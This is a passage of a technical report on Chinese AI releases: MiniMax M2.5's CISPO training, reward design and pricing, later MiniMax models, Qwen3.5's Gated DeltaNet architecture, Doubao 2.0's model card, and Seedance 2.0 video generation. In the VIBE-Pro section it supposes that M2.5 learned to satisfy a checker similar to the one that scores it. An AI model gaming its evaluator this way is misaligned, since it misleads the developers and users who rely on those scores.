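In this formula, oᵢₜ is token *t* of rollout *i*, and π is the probability the current model gives it. |oᵢ| is the rollout's length, so the formula averages over all tokens in a group of rollouts, and E averages over tasks. A is the advantage, which is positive for tokens that training should make more likely. The importance ratio r sets the token's weight, up to a maximum of 1 + ε. The lower limit of 0 has no effect because a ratio of two probabilities cannot be negative. With sg ("stop gradient"), the program treats the token's weight as a fixed number when it calculates how to change the model.

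The table compares CISPO with GRPO and the double-sided clipping Zhipu used for GLM-5's agent training. It shows how much weight each method gives a token, relative to the token's advantage, assuming an upper limit of 1.28 for all three and a lower limit of 0.8 for the first two. MiniMax has not published the limit it used for M2.5.

| Importance ratio | Advantage | GRPO | Double-sided clipping | CISPO |
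|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Positive | Ignored | Ignored | 1.28 |
| 15 | Negative | 15 | Ignored | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | Positive | 0.1 | Ignored | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | Negative | Ignored | Ignored | 0.1 |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes CISPO as a trade-off. Capping the weights makes the corrections slightly wrong on average but less erratic, and the model can still learn from every token.

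The evidence for CISPO is fairly good. In MiniMax's test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO, a ByteDance algorithm, on competition mathematics after half as many training steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites Khatri and colleagues (2025), who found that CISPO had the highest performance ceiling of the recent algorithms they studied. MiniMax's test, however, did not include double-sided clipping, and its mathematics problems were much shorter than M2.5's agent tasks.

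### Rewards for process and time

An agent may take thousands of actions before it learns whether it has succeeded. MiniMax therefore combined three rewards at each step:

rₜ = α · r(process) + β · r(speed) + r(perf)

The last term measures success at the task. The process term penalises faults such as mixing languages or calling a tool in the wrong format, and rewards well-structured reasoning. MiniMax has not published the values of the weights α and β.

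MiniMax calculates the advantage at each step by adding up only the rewards from that step onwards and subtracting a baseline. Suppose an agent is penalized 0.1 for a formatting error at step 1 and earns 1 for finishing at step 3. Before the baseline is subtracted, step 1 gets a credit of 0.9 and steps 2 and 3 get 1 each, so the error doesn't reduce the credit for later steps. But step 2 gets full credit even if the agent spent it reading an irrelevant file. The process reward mostly checks whether a step is well formed and does little to measure whether it helped.

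The speed term compares the time a rollout took with a reference time. The rollout time includes waiting for tools and sub-agents, which encourages running several tools at once. Moonshot's limit on critical steps had a similar purpose, but MiniMax measured elapsed time.

MiniMax says M2.5 completed SWE-bench Verified "37% faster" than M2.1. The average time per task fell by 27%, from 31.3 minutes to 22.8, which is a 37% increase in speed (31.3 ÷ 22.8 = 1.37). Token use fell by only 5%, from 3.72 million to 3.52 million per task, so lower token use explains little of the gain. MiniMax credits parallel tool calls, among other improvements. The speed reward may well have encouraged these calls, but MiniMax does not say in its launch post whether both models generated tokens at the same rate in this comparison.

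### What an hour costs

MiniMax promised "intelligence too cheap to meter" and said that M2.5 costs $1 an hour to run at 100 tokens per second. The version that runs at that speed, M2.5-Lightning, launched at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens.

At 100 tokens per second, the model produces 360,000 output tokens in an hour, which cost $0.86. The remaining $0.14 of a $1 budget buys about 450,000 input tokens, or 1.3 per output token. That may be enough for long answers to short questions, but an agent uses far more input tokens than output tokens.

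By MiniMax's own figures, M2.5 used 3.52 million tokens and took 22.8 minutes per SWE-bench task. If it wrote continuously at 100 tokens per second, it would produce about 137,000 tokens in that time, so at least 96% of the tokens would be input. Most of the input was the same text repeated, because the agent resends its history with each request.

The bill therefore depends mainly on caching, the reuse of saved calculations for text the model has already processed. MiniMax's current price list, *Pay as You Go*, gives a price of $0.03 per million tokens for reading from the cache, a tenth of the normal input price, and $0.375 per million for storing new text. The table uses these cache prices and the launch prices to estimate the cost of one SWE-bench task on the fast version, assuming 3.42 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens.

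| | No caching | 90% of input read from cache, the rest stored |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| Input | $1.03 | $0.22 |
| Total per task | $1.27 | $0.46 |
| Total per hour of such tasks | $3.33 | $1.21 |

MiniMax's figure of $1 an hour is roughly right for an agent with good caching, but without it the cost is more than three times as high. A long coding session can probably read 90% of its input from the cache, since each request adds only a little to the history. An agent that keeps deleting old messages will read less from the cache, because the saved calculations no longer apply to the text after a deletion.

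The standard version runs at 50 tokens per second. MiniMax's launch post says it costs half as much as Lightning, but this seems to be true only of output. *Day 0 Support*, a post by Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer for the software company LiteLLM, lists input at $0.30 per million tokens for both versions, as does MiniMax's current price list. At those prices, the task in the table would cost $1.15 on the standard version without caching and $0.34 with it. MiniMax's claim that $10,000 pays for four copies running all year refers to the standard version. At $0.30 an hour, four copies would cost $10,512 a year, but output alone accounts for $0.22 of that hourly cost, leaving $0.08 for input.

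M2.5 cost the same per token as the model it replaced, M2.1, whose prices appear in MiniMax's January price list. In February, MiniMax offered a better model at the old price, which was already low. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to mlabonne, while GLM-5 cost $1 and $3.20. MiniMax reports that a SWE-bench task cost a tenth as much on M2.5 as on Opus 4.6.

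MiniMax may not have been selling at a loss, despite the low price. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that running the model on Nvidia's B200 chips costs $0.11 per million tokens at 46 tokens per second for each user, and $0.35 at 85 tokens per second. MiniMax charges an average of $0.75 per million tokens for the standard version when input and output are equal. The estimate assumes short prompts and leaves out the cost of training, and MiniMax may use other chips. The estimate does show why MiniMax charges more for the fast version, since less than doubling the speed roughly triples the hardware cost.

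A cheap run can also become expensive if someone has to correct its mistakes. In early reports, OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, described M2.5 as strong but occasionally careless. It sometimes pushed code to the wrong branch of a project or missed formatting instructions. The model was not yet consistent enough for production work, according to mlabonne.

### Company claims and internal tests

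MiniMax says M2.5 completes 30% of the company's tasks without help, in departments from research to sales and human resources, and writes 80% of the company's newly committed code. Nobody outside MiniMax can check either figure, and the company does not define a task or say how much its staff correct the results. The share of code is also a poor measure of work saved, since a model can write many lines that take a person a long time to review. M2.5 had also trained on MiniMax's own tasks, so other companies should expect less from it.

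Several of the launch results come from tests that MiniMax built itself: VIBE-Pro (building apps), RISE (web research), GDPval-MM (office work), MEWC (Excel competition problems) and a test of financial modelling. The claim that M2.5 equals Claude Opus 4.5 at building apps relies on VIBE-Pro, in which an AI agent checks how an app works and looks. MiniMax had used a similar checker to choose the model's training examples, so M2.5 may have learned to build apps that score well with such a checker.

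In GDPval-MM, an AI judge compares two models' work on the same office task. M2.5's average win rate was 59.0%, up from 24.6% for its predecessor but below Opus 4.6's 73.5%, according to ARY News' *MiniMax unveils M2.5 model to rival Anthropic, OpenAI*. M2.5 also trailed Opus 4.6 in Artificial Analysis' version of the test, which uses a different scale, by 35.0 to 55.0.

M2.5, which focused on agent work, did worse than M2.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. By MiniMax's own figures, it scored 19.4% without tools, compared with 22.2% for M2.1.

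### M2.7, M3 and M4

M2.7, released in March, kept M2.5's size and improved most at office work. Its score rose from 33.8 to 57.0 on MiniMax's financial modelling test and from 35.0 to 50.0 on Artificial Analysis' office test. M2.7 also helped develop itself. It read training logs, fixed faults and adjusted settings, which MiniMax says covered 30% to 50% of its reinforcement learning team's daily work on new versions. In one trial, M2.7 rewrote its own programming harness over 100 rounds without human help, which raised its score on internal tests by 30%.

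The advertised input and output prices stayed the same, but the price of cache reads doubled to $0.06 per million tokens, according to MiniMax's price list. This would raise the standard version's bill for the well-cached task above from $0.34 to $0.43, or about 27%.

M3, released on 1 June, was larger, with about 428 billion total and 23 billion active parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*. It accepts images and video and has a context window of 1 million tokens. MiniMax had kept full attention for the M2 series because it found no method that used less computing and reliably matched it. When it limited some layers to nearby tokens, the score on one test at 128,000 tokens fell from 90 to 72. M3 instead uses a sparse method that selects blocks of text, because full attention requires a great deal of computing at 1 million tokens. The Decoder's *MiniMax M3 open-weight model with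 a million-token context challenges proprietary leaders* reports that at this length M3 needs a twentieth of its predecessor's computing per token.

MiniMax also tightened its licences. M2.5's weights came with a modified MIT licence, according to NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview*. M2.7's licence required written permission for commercial use, as DataNorth's *MiniMax launches M3* notes, and NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* lists a non-commercial licence for M3. The stricter terms make it harder for other companies to host the models at lower prices than MiniMax charges.

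MiniMax stopped promoting its flagship as a small model when it released M4 on 3 December. M4 has 2.74 trillion total parameters and 66 billion active ones, nearly seven times as many active parameters as M2.5. Liu (2026), in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*, gives its overseas price as $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, more than two and a half times the price of standard M2.5. Cache reads cost $0.05, slightly less than with M2.7.

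## Qwen3.5 and Doubao 2.0: the models of the two large platforms

Alibaba and ByteDance own large cloud businesses and chatbot apps with millions of daily users, so they can put a new model into their own products at once, whereas Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have to persuade customers to choose their models. Alibaba published the weights of its February model, Qwen3.5, and described its design. ByteDance did not release the weights of Doubao 2.0, also from February, and disclosed little about how it built the models, but it published detailed figures on how customers use them.

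Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3.5, one with open weights and one proprietary (Willison, 2026). The open version is an 807-gigabyte download. The proprietary version, Qwen3.5-Plus, runs on Alibaba's own cloud and has a context window of 1 million tokens and built-in tools. According to the Qwen team's model card, the open version handles about 262,000 tokens, and operators can extend this to about 1 million.

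### How Gated DeltaNet works

A model with full attention keeps a record of every earlier token in each layer, called the cache. GLM-5 also keeps a cache but uses only part of it at a time. Three quarters of Qwen3.5's layers combine the earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size instead of keeping a separate record of each. They use a method called Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh developed at MIT and Nvidia and described in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024).

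The memory is a grid of numbers, S. For each new token, the layer calculates a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, the content to store under that label. It then updates the grid:

Sₜ = αₜ · Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ

Sₜ₋₁ is the memory before the token and Sₜ the memory after it. The part in brackets erases some of what the memory held under the new value's key, and the last term then writes the new value under that key. I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the memory unchanged. β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value the new one replaces. α, also between 0 and 1, fades the whole memory, so the model can clear it when the text changes subject. The layer calculates both numbers for each token. To look something up, it multiplies the memory by a query, which returns the values stored under keys similar to the query.

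Suppose the memory returns 10 for some key, and a new token brings a value of 4 for the same key. (Real values are lists of numbers.) The simplest earlier methods of this kind add the two and return 14, which is neither value. With α = 1 and β = 1, Gated DeltaNet replaces the 10 with 4. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it averages them to 7. Lowering α to 0.9 then fades the old value further, and the result is 6.5.

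The memory stays the same size because each update changes the numbers in the grid without adding a row or column. According to the Qwen team's figures, each Gated DeltaNet layer has 64 heads with lists of 128 numbers, so it needs 64 grids of 128 by 128, or about 1.05 million numbers. A full attention layer in Qwen3.5 stores 1,024 numbers per token, so its cache reaches the same size after about 1,000 tokens and keeps growing.

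Qwen3.5 has 60 layers in 15 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full attention layer. The table shows how many numbers the model has to store for one text, estimated from the published dimensions.

| Tokens in the text | 45 Gated DeltaNet layers | 15 full attention layers | Total | If all 60 layers used full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 million | 15 million | 63 million | 61 million |
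| 32,000 | 47 million | 0.49 billion | 0.54 billion | 2.0 billion |
| 256,000 | 47 million | 3.9 billion | 4.0 billion | 15.7 billion |
| 1 million | 47 million | 15.4 billion | 15.4 billion | 61.4 billion |

The hybrid saves nothing on a short question, but on a long text it needs only about a quarter of the memory.

### Why a quarter of the layers keep full attention

Each grid has a fixed size, which limits how many facts it can store separately. With keys of 128 numbers, it can hold at most 128 keys that don't interfere with each other. Beyond that, stored values start to mix, which Yang and colleagues call memory collisions.

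The researchers tested this on models with 1.3 billion parameters by hiding a long random identifier in a text and asking the model to repeat it. Gated DeltaNet succeeded 86.6% of the time in texts of 1,000 tokens and 84.2% at 2,000, but only 27.6% at 4,000. Mamba2, a similar method without the correction step, succeeded 4.6% of the time at 4,000. These models were much smaller than Qwen3.5, but the limit comes from the method itself. A coding agent often needs an exact file name or line of code from much earlier, so Qwen3.5 needs some layers that still hold every token.

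The ratio of three Gated DeltaNet layers to each attention layer is a compromise between memory use and recall. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a technical guide to reinforcement learning, reports experiments in which equal numbers of the two layers wasted memory on the cache, while seven Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer lost too much recall. Three teams reached the three-to-one ratio independently.

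The guide calls the Gated DeltaNet layers the backbone of the model because removing them made its predictions far worse than removing the attention layers did. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose more than 35,000-fold without the Gated DeltaNet layers and about 82-fold without the attention layers, and either increase would ruin the model. This is weak evidence about which kind matters more, since the model has three times as many Gated DeltaNet layers as attention layers.

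The design has disadvantages. The computation in the 15 attention layers still grows with the square of the text's length. *TokenGate* (2026), a paper on shortening prompts, notes that an operator can remove individual tokens from a cache but not from a Gated DeltaNet memory. *What Broke & Why* also reports that drafting several tokens ahead, which speeds up GLM-5, brings little benefit with this design. It adds that the special software the Gated DeltaNet layers need caused crashes in training.

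### Decoding speed

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the launch post, compares how fast the new model generates text with two older ones.

| Compared with | With 32,000 tokens of context | With 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (over 1 trillion parameters) | 8.6 times as fast | 19 times |
| Qwen3-235B (22 billion active parameters) | 3.5 times | 7.2 times |

The advantage grows with the length of the text because a chip must read both the model's active parameters and the cache from memory for each new token, and only the cache grows with the text. Suppose an older model takes one unit of time to read its parameters and one to read a cache of 32,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, the cache takes eight units, for a total of nine. A model with the same parameters but a cache a quarter of the size takes 1.25 units at 32,000 tokens and 3 at 256,000, which makes it 1.6 times as fast at the shorter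 length and 3 times as fast at the longer one. The advantage almost doubles, much as it does in Alibaba's figures.

The comparison with Qwen3-235B is a better measure of the new design. Qwen3-Max is a much larger model, so some of the 19-fold gain over it comes from Qwen3.5's smaller size. But Qwen3.5 has more total parameters than Qwen3-235B and only about a quarter fewer active ones, which could explain a gain of perhaps 1.3 times. Most of the rest probably comes from the smaller cache, although Alibaba also changed the number format and trained the model to predict several tokens at once, and the company does not measure these effects separately.

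Alibaba's figures are for throughput, which normally means the total number of tokens a set of servers produces for all its users. A smaller cache lets the same chips serve more people at once. The 19-fold gain therefore mostly lowers Alibaba's costs, and a single user would not see text appear 19 times faster.

### Training Qwen3.5

Alibaba used to sell separate models for text and for images, Qwen and Qwen-VL. It trained Qwen3.5 on both together from an early stage. Moonshot also combined them for K2.5, but starting halfway through training. Alibaba Cloud reports that training on mixed text, images and video ran at almost the same speed as training on text alone. It does not give the exact amount of data, the share of images or when it added them, so Alibaba's choice can't be compared with Moonshot's experiment on timing.

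Alibaba also expanded the vocabulary from 150,000 tokens to 250,000. The larger vocabulary contains more whole words, so the model needs fewer tokens for the same sentence. Alibaba says this makes it 10% to 60% more efficient in most languages. The model covers 201 languages and dialects, up from 119.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5's base model came first or tied for first on all 18 tests in Alibaba's comparison with four other Chinese base models. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2 base model, which has more than twice as many parameters. Moonshot's newer K2.5 scored slightly higher than the finished Qwen3.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 76.8 to 76.4.

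Alibaba attributes most of the gains from later training to using many more and much harder reinforcement learning tasks. Like Zhipu and MiniMax, it used asynchronous training. It also recorded which experts were chosen in each rollout and reused those choices during training, to keep its inference and training engines consistent. Alibaba says that these and other changes made training three to five times as fast.

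The results fit this emphasis on agents. The finished model scored 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work in a command line, compared with 22.5 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On a test of tool use, it scored 46.1, compared with 33.5 for the earlier model. It did slightly worse on competition mathematics, scoring 94.8 on one set of problems, compared with 98.0.

### Doubao 2.0 and its model card

Of ByteDance's three general models, Pro is for long reasoning and complicated tasks, Lite balances quality against speed, and Mini is for handling many requests at once, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*. The fourth model, Code, is for programming. ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) introduces the series as Pro, Lite and Mini, and gives test results only for those three. ByteDance linked to a model card at launch, and Hugging Face's page for the *Seed2.0 Model Card* lists 30 June as the date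 it was published as a paper.

The card mainly contains usage data, test scores and examples. Its introduction and results give no parameter counts, architecture or quantity of training data, so readers cannot use it to estimate how much computing Doubao 2.0 needs, which is easy to do for Qwen3.5. ByteDance writes that it systematically added specialised knowledge from many fields, because models good at mathematics and code often know too little to help in a particular profession. It does not say where this knowledge came from.

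ByteDance discloses much more about its customers. Among businesses in mainland China that agreed to share their data, internet companies accounted for the vast majority of use, while manufacturing, cars and communications each made up less than 1%. The most common task was extracting information from material such as documents and user feedback. Coding was one of the smaller categories. Developers who used ByteDance's models as coding agents mostly had them work on the visible parts of websites and fix bugs.

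These figures shaped the models. ByteDance says it prioritised instruction-following, specialised knowledge and stability on long texts for the Doubao app, and code reasoning and the quality of web pages for TRAE. A company with hundreds of millions of users has more evidence of what people want than a start-up does. But its data come from how customers used the previous models, and ByteDance itself suspects that manufacturers stayed away because those models weren't good enough.

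### Results on long tasks

The card emphasizes "real-world complexity", work that requires many steps and professional knowledge. The table shows ByteDance's own results for Pro and three American models.

| Test | Task | Doubao 2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | Build a whole program from a description | 27.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 34.2 |
| SWE-Evo | Upgrade a program using only its release notes | 8.5 | 12.5 | 27.1 | 8.9 |
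| WorldTravel (text) | Make a plan with many steps | 23.3 | 32.7 | 21.3 | 14.7 |
| Complex workflows (in-house) | Follow long business instructions | 64.7 | 45.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Customer support (in-house) | Answer from a company's documents | 72.4 | 63.6 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| GDPVal-Diamond | Professional work | 21.3 | 26.9 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| XpertBench | Professional work | 64.5 | 53.3 | 50.5 | 53.1 |

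Pro was weakest on long programming jobs. It came last of these four models on both coding tests. ByteDance helped to build the first test, so it is unlikely to be biased against Pro. ByteDance admits to "considerable gaps with Claude" in coding and names both tests as examples. Yet later in the same card it cites "distinctive gains on SWE-Evo" as a sign of strength, although Pro scored 8.5 on that test, below the 10.6 of ByteDance's smaller model, Lite.

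The results for professional work depend on the test. Pro led GPT-5.2 by 11 points on XpertBench but trailed it by more than 5 on GDPVal-Diamond, ByteDance's selection of office tasks from GDPval. ByteDance built XpertBench to be comparable to that selection. It also says it explicitly optimised the model for customer service, where Pro came first. These scores are probably some evidence of how Pro performs in ByteDance's main markets, but poor evidence of how it performs on other kinds of work.

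ByteDance tried to be fair to its rivals on the general agent tests by using either the rival's published score or ByteDance's own measurement, whichever was higher.

The card also describes individual successes. In one, the model was given an empty folder and a description of a small Python library. It wrote the library in 37 rounds of work, fixing its mistakes until the code passed all 22 tests, which the model had also written. In another, it spent 79 rounds upgrading a data-management program. These examples show that the model can sustain a long job, but its low average scores on the same two benchmarks suggest that they were not typical.

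Factual accuracy may matter more to people who use the Doubao app. Pro scored 71.2 on FactScore, which measures how accurate the facts in longer answers are, while the three American models scored between 91 and 93. ByteDance calls Pro "competitive" at avoiding made-up facts, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of about 20 points. Pro also scored 54.0 on a test of finding repeated items in long texts, where GPT-5.2 scored 89.4. ByteDance argues that this weakness has little effect on ordinary users.

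### Two claims about price

Recode China AI reports that Alibaba presented Qwen3.5-Plus as costing about one eighteenth as much as Gemini 3 Pro. ByteDance says Doubao 2.0 costs roughly a tenth as much as leading models. The table compares prices per million tokens. For Gemini, it uses the lower rates of $2 for input and $12 for output, which ByteDance lists in its card.

| Model | Seller | Input | Output | Gemini's output price, as a multiple |
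|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Alibaba Cloud, mainland China | $0.12 (¥0.8) | $0.69 (¥4.8) | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | OpenRouter | $0.40 | $2.40 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5, open version | Together AI | $0.60 | $3.60 | 3.3 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | ByteDance | $0.47 (¥3.41) | $2.37 (¥17.04) | 5.1 |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | ByteDance | $0.09 (¥0.64) | $0.53 (¥3.83) | 23 |
| Doubao 2.0 Mini | ByteDance | $0.03 (¥0.22) | $0.31 (¥2.24) | 39 |

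Alibaba's figure is correct for customers in mainland China. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, roughly the rate ByteDance uses in its card, Gemini costs exactly 18 times as much as Qwen3.5-Plus for both input and output. But developers who bought Qwen3.5-Plus through OpenRouter paid more than three times the mainland price, or one fifth of Gemini's price. Together AI offers the open version, *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, for less than one third of Gemini's price.

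As with K2.5, the actual saving also depends on how many tokens a task takes. Alibaba's own tests only loosely support the claim of "comparable performance". Qwen3.5 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro at fixing software bugs (76.4 to 76.2) but much lower on Humanity's Last Exam (28.7 to 37.5).

ByteDance's factor of ten is right for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, which cost about 10.5 times as much as Doubao 2.0 Pro. GPT-5.2 cost only 3.7 times as much as Pro for input and 5.9 times as much for output. ByteDance's prices vary, and the card gives one representative figure for each model. By those figures, a Chinese customer paid about four times as much for Pro as for Qwen3.5-Plus, and a fifth less for Lite than for Qwen3.5-Plus.

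### TRAE and other coding tools

TRAE is a program in which developers write, run and correct code with help from an AI model. ByteDance, which launched TRAE in 2025, promoted Doubao 2.0's Code model together with it. According to ChinaTalk, developers can select the model directly in TRAE but need an access key to connect it to a rival program themselves. ChinaTalk thinks ByteDance wants to build a complete environment for AI coding.

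ByteDance also used TRAE to develop the models, testing them on TRAE tasks based on real development work and choosing their coding priorities with TRAE in mind. The arrangement resembles the way ByteDance put Pro in the Doubao app. Developers who like the editor will probably try the model that comes with it, and ByteDance may learn from their work what to improve. Developers are less likely to choose the Code model on quality alone, given the weak results on long programming jobs, although Code may do better than the general models in the card.

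Alibaba has its own coding tool, Qwen Code, but in its launch post it also encouraged developers to use Qwen3.5 in other companies' tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Alibaba and ByteDance both earn money when developers send requests to their clouds, but Alibaba was more willing to let another company provide the coding tool.

### Why Alibaba published weights and ByteDance did not

According to the Qwen team's documentation, Alibaba releases its open models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* explains that Alibaba does this because open weights attract developers, many of whom then pay to run the models on Alibaba Cloud.

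The drawback is that developers can use Qwen3.5 through another cloud provider, such as Together AI, which can sell access without paying Alibaba for a licence. Alibaba reduced this risk by giving its hosted version extra tools and a longer default context window, and by charging less for it.

In its launch post, ByteDance did not explain why it kept Doubao 2.0's weights private. Its popular app does not fully explain the choice, because Alibaba also has an app and a cloud business. The more important difference may be that ByteDance needed outside developers less. Doubao was already China's most popular chatbot, and releasing the weights would have let other cloud companies sell the same model. ByteDance does not object to open weights in general, since it had earlier released the weights of a 36-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA's *Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct* describes as ready for commercial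 use.

The contrast between the companies was also smaller than it looked in February. Alibaba had not published the weights of its largest models, the Max series. Qwen3.5, whose weights it published, is less than half the size of Qwen3-Max but performs about as well.

### Later releases

Quartz (2026) reports that Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion total parameters, on 3 August and planned to publish the weights a week later. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, confirms that Alibaba published them. According to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), the model was an enlarged version of Qwen3.5's design and the first Max model with open weights.

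Three months later Alibaba reversed this decision and launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing the weights, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). The model costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and customers can use it only through Alibaba's cloud and apps. According to the Chinese news report *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (凤凰网, 2026), it has as many total parameters as Qwen3.8-Max but uses a new form of sparse attention, and Alibaba plans to publish small and medium-sized Qwen4 models.

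Alibaba has therefore returned to its earlier practice of selling access to its largest model and giving away smaller ones. The most likely reason is money, because other companies can't undercut Alibaba's price for a model that only Alibaba can host. crypto.news had already interpreted the end of Qwen Code's free tier as part of a wider move by Chinese companies towards charging for AI.

ByteDance appears not to have released Doubao 2.0's weights. In the summer it published the model card as a paper with more information about the tests, but Hugging Face's page for the paper lists no model to download.

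## Seedance 2.0: video generation and the copyright dispute

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 two days before Doubao 2.0 and disclosed even less about how it built the model. Seedance can turn a few lines of text into a film scene with sound. Many of the scenes people made in the first days featured famous actors or film characters, and Hollywood objected almost immediately.

### What goes in and what comes out

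A user writes a description and can add up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. The model generates 4 to 15 seconds of video at 480p or 720p, both below full high definition, with stereo sound. The sound can include speech, effects and music, timed to match the picture.

The model can imitate the added material. For example, a user could upload a photograph of a friend, a clip of a dancer and a song, then ask for a video of the friend doing that dance to the song. ByteDance's paper, *Seedance 2.0* (De Chen, Liyang Chen and colleagues, 2026), also describes replacing a character in an existing video, copying a visual style, and continuing a clip forwards or backwards in time. The model can cut between several shots within one clip, which ChinaTalk thought made the results feel more like an edited production than those of Kuaishou's Kling 3.0.

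### How joint generation works

Most current video generators use a method called diffusion. In training, a program mixes real clips with random noise, and the network learns to undo the mixing. A common version of the mixture is

xₜ = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

where x is the real clip, ε is noise and t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. The text and any reference material guide every step. At 24 frames per second, a 15-second clip in 720p contains about 330 million pixels, so developers usually compress the video into a much smaller set of numbers and remove the noise there.

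An older way to add sound is to give a finished silent video to a second model, which has to fit the sound to a picture it cannot change. If a character's mouth moves for two seconds, a three-second sentence won't fit. A joint model produces picture and sound together, and each influences the other at every step, so the length of a sentence can affect how long the mouth moves, and a drumbeat can affect when a dancer lands.

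ByteDance confirms that Seedance 2.0 generates sound and picture jointly. Its paper also mentions a "unified, highly efficient, and large-scale architecture" and an upgraded audio module, and reports test results. It does not give the number of parameters, describe the training data or say whether the model uses diffusion. The explanation above therefore describes how such models generally work, and Seedance may differ.

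### ByteDance's own ratings

ByteDance compared Seedance 2.0 with its predecessor and with models from Kuaishou (Kling), Google (Veo) and OpenAI (Sora), using a test it designed. It brought in experts from advertising and game production to judge the more subjective qualities without knowing which model had made each clip. The table shows average ratings out of 5 for videos made from text alone.

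| Quality | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 1.5 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 2.39 | 3.10 | 2.73 | 2.69 |
| Following the description | 3.43 | 2.59 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Visual appeal | 3.67 | 3.19 | 3.36 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.88 | 2.74 | 2.62 | 2.76 |
| Match of sound and picture | 3.75 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.54 | 2.65 |
| Following sound instructions | 3.56 | 2.69 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 2.92 |

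In ByteDance's own test, 67% of Seedance 2.0's ratings for motion were 4 or 5, compared with 28% for Kling 3.0 and 7% for Veo 3.1. Only 10% of Seedance 2.0's motion ratings were 5, the highest score.

The Chinese opera and regional dialects in ByteDance's test can't explain much of Seedance's lead, though a company that designs its own test can favour its own product. Seedance's sound quality scored lowest on dialects, at 2.82, and highest on English speech, at 4.17. The results for narrow categories are less reliable than the averages because the published percentages fit a total of only 326 motion ratings, or about eleven for each of the 30 categories.

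Seedance's lead was smaller when the video had to start from a given image. It scored 3.35 for motion, against 2.80 for Kling 3.0, and was only 0.13 points ahead at preserving the image. Seedance had the highest overall average in every dimension of every task, as ByteDance states, but it did not lead in all the individual jobs. At extending a video, it scored 1.93 out of 3 for following the task, against 2.78 for Veo 3.1, though Veo's job was easier because it can extend only videos that it generated itself. Another Kling model was much better at keeping the opening frame intact while copying a movement from a reference clip (4.31 to 2.71, out of 5).

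### Public votes on Arena

Arena, a website created by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, provides evidence from outside the company. Its users see two videos from unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into scores like those of chess players. On 8 April, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking with 1450, ahead of Veo 3.1 with 1371. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 79 points corresponds to an expected win rate of

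1 / (1 + 10^(−79/400)) ≈ 0.61

Voters would therefore prefer Seedance's video in about 61 of 100 comparisons, or roughly 58 to 64 given both models' margins of error. Arena still labelled the score preliminary after 2,702 votes. For videos made from an image, Seedance led xAI's Grok Imagine by 29 points, a win rate of only 54%.

The votes confirm that Seedance was first in April but suggest a smaller lead than ByteDance's ratings do. If Arena's voters had judged only motion and scored the videos as ByteDance's raters did, Seedance would have beaten Veo about 85% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The actual rate was probably lower because voters also care about other things and write their own prompts, which may be easier than ByteDance's. Kling 3.0, which came second for motion in ByteDance's test, is not in Arena's top five for text-to-video.

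ByteDance points out that its model won at 720p against rivals at 1080p and concludes that good motion matters more to viewers than resolution. Arena's ranking supports the claim about resolution, since Google's 1080p entry scored only two points higher than the same model's standard entry, well within the margin of error.

### Remaining faults

ByteDance's paper lists the faults that remain:

- small deformations of people and objects
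- implausible movement in unusual situations
- fine visual noise
- distorted or noisy sound
- lip movements that don't match the speech when several people talk

When it works from reference material, the model is also unreliable at keeping several people consistent, reproducing written text and making complicated edits. It sometimes omits a requested edit or alters parts of the picture that should stay the same. When it extends an existing video, the colours may shift, and people may disappear or appear twice.

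These last faults matter most to anyone making a longer film. Each clip is limited to 15 seconds, so a five-minute film needs at least 20 clips, and the same characters have to look and sound alike in all of them.

### The viral clips

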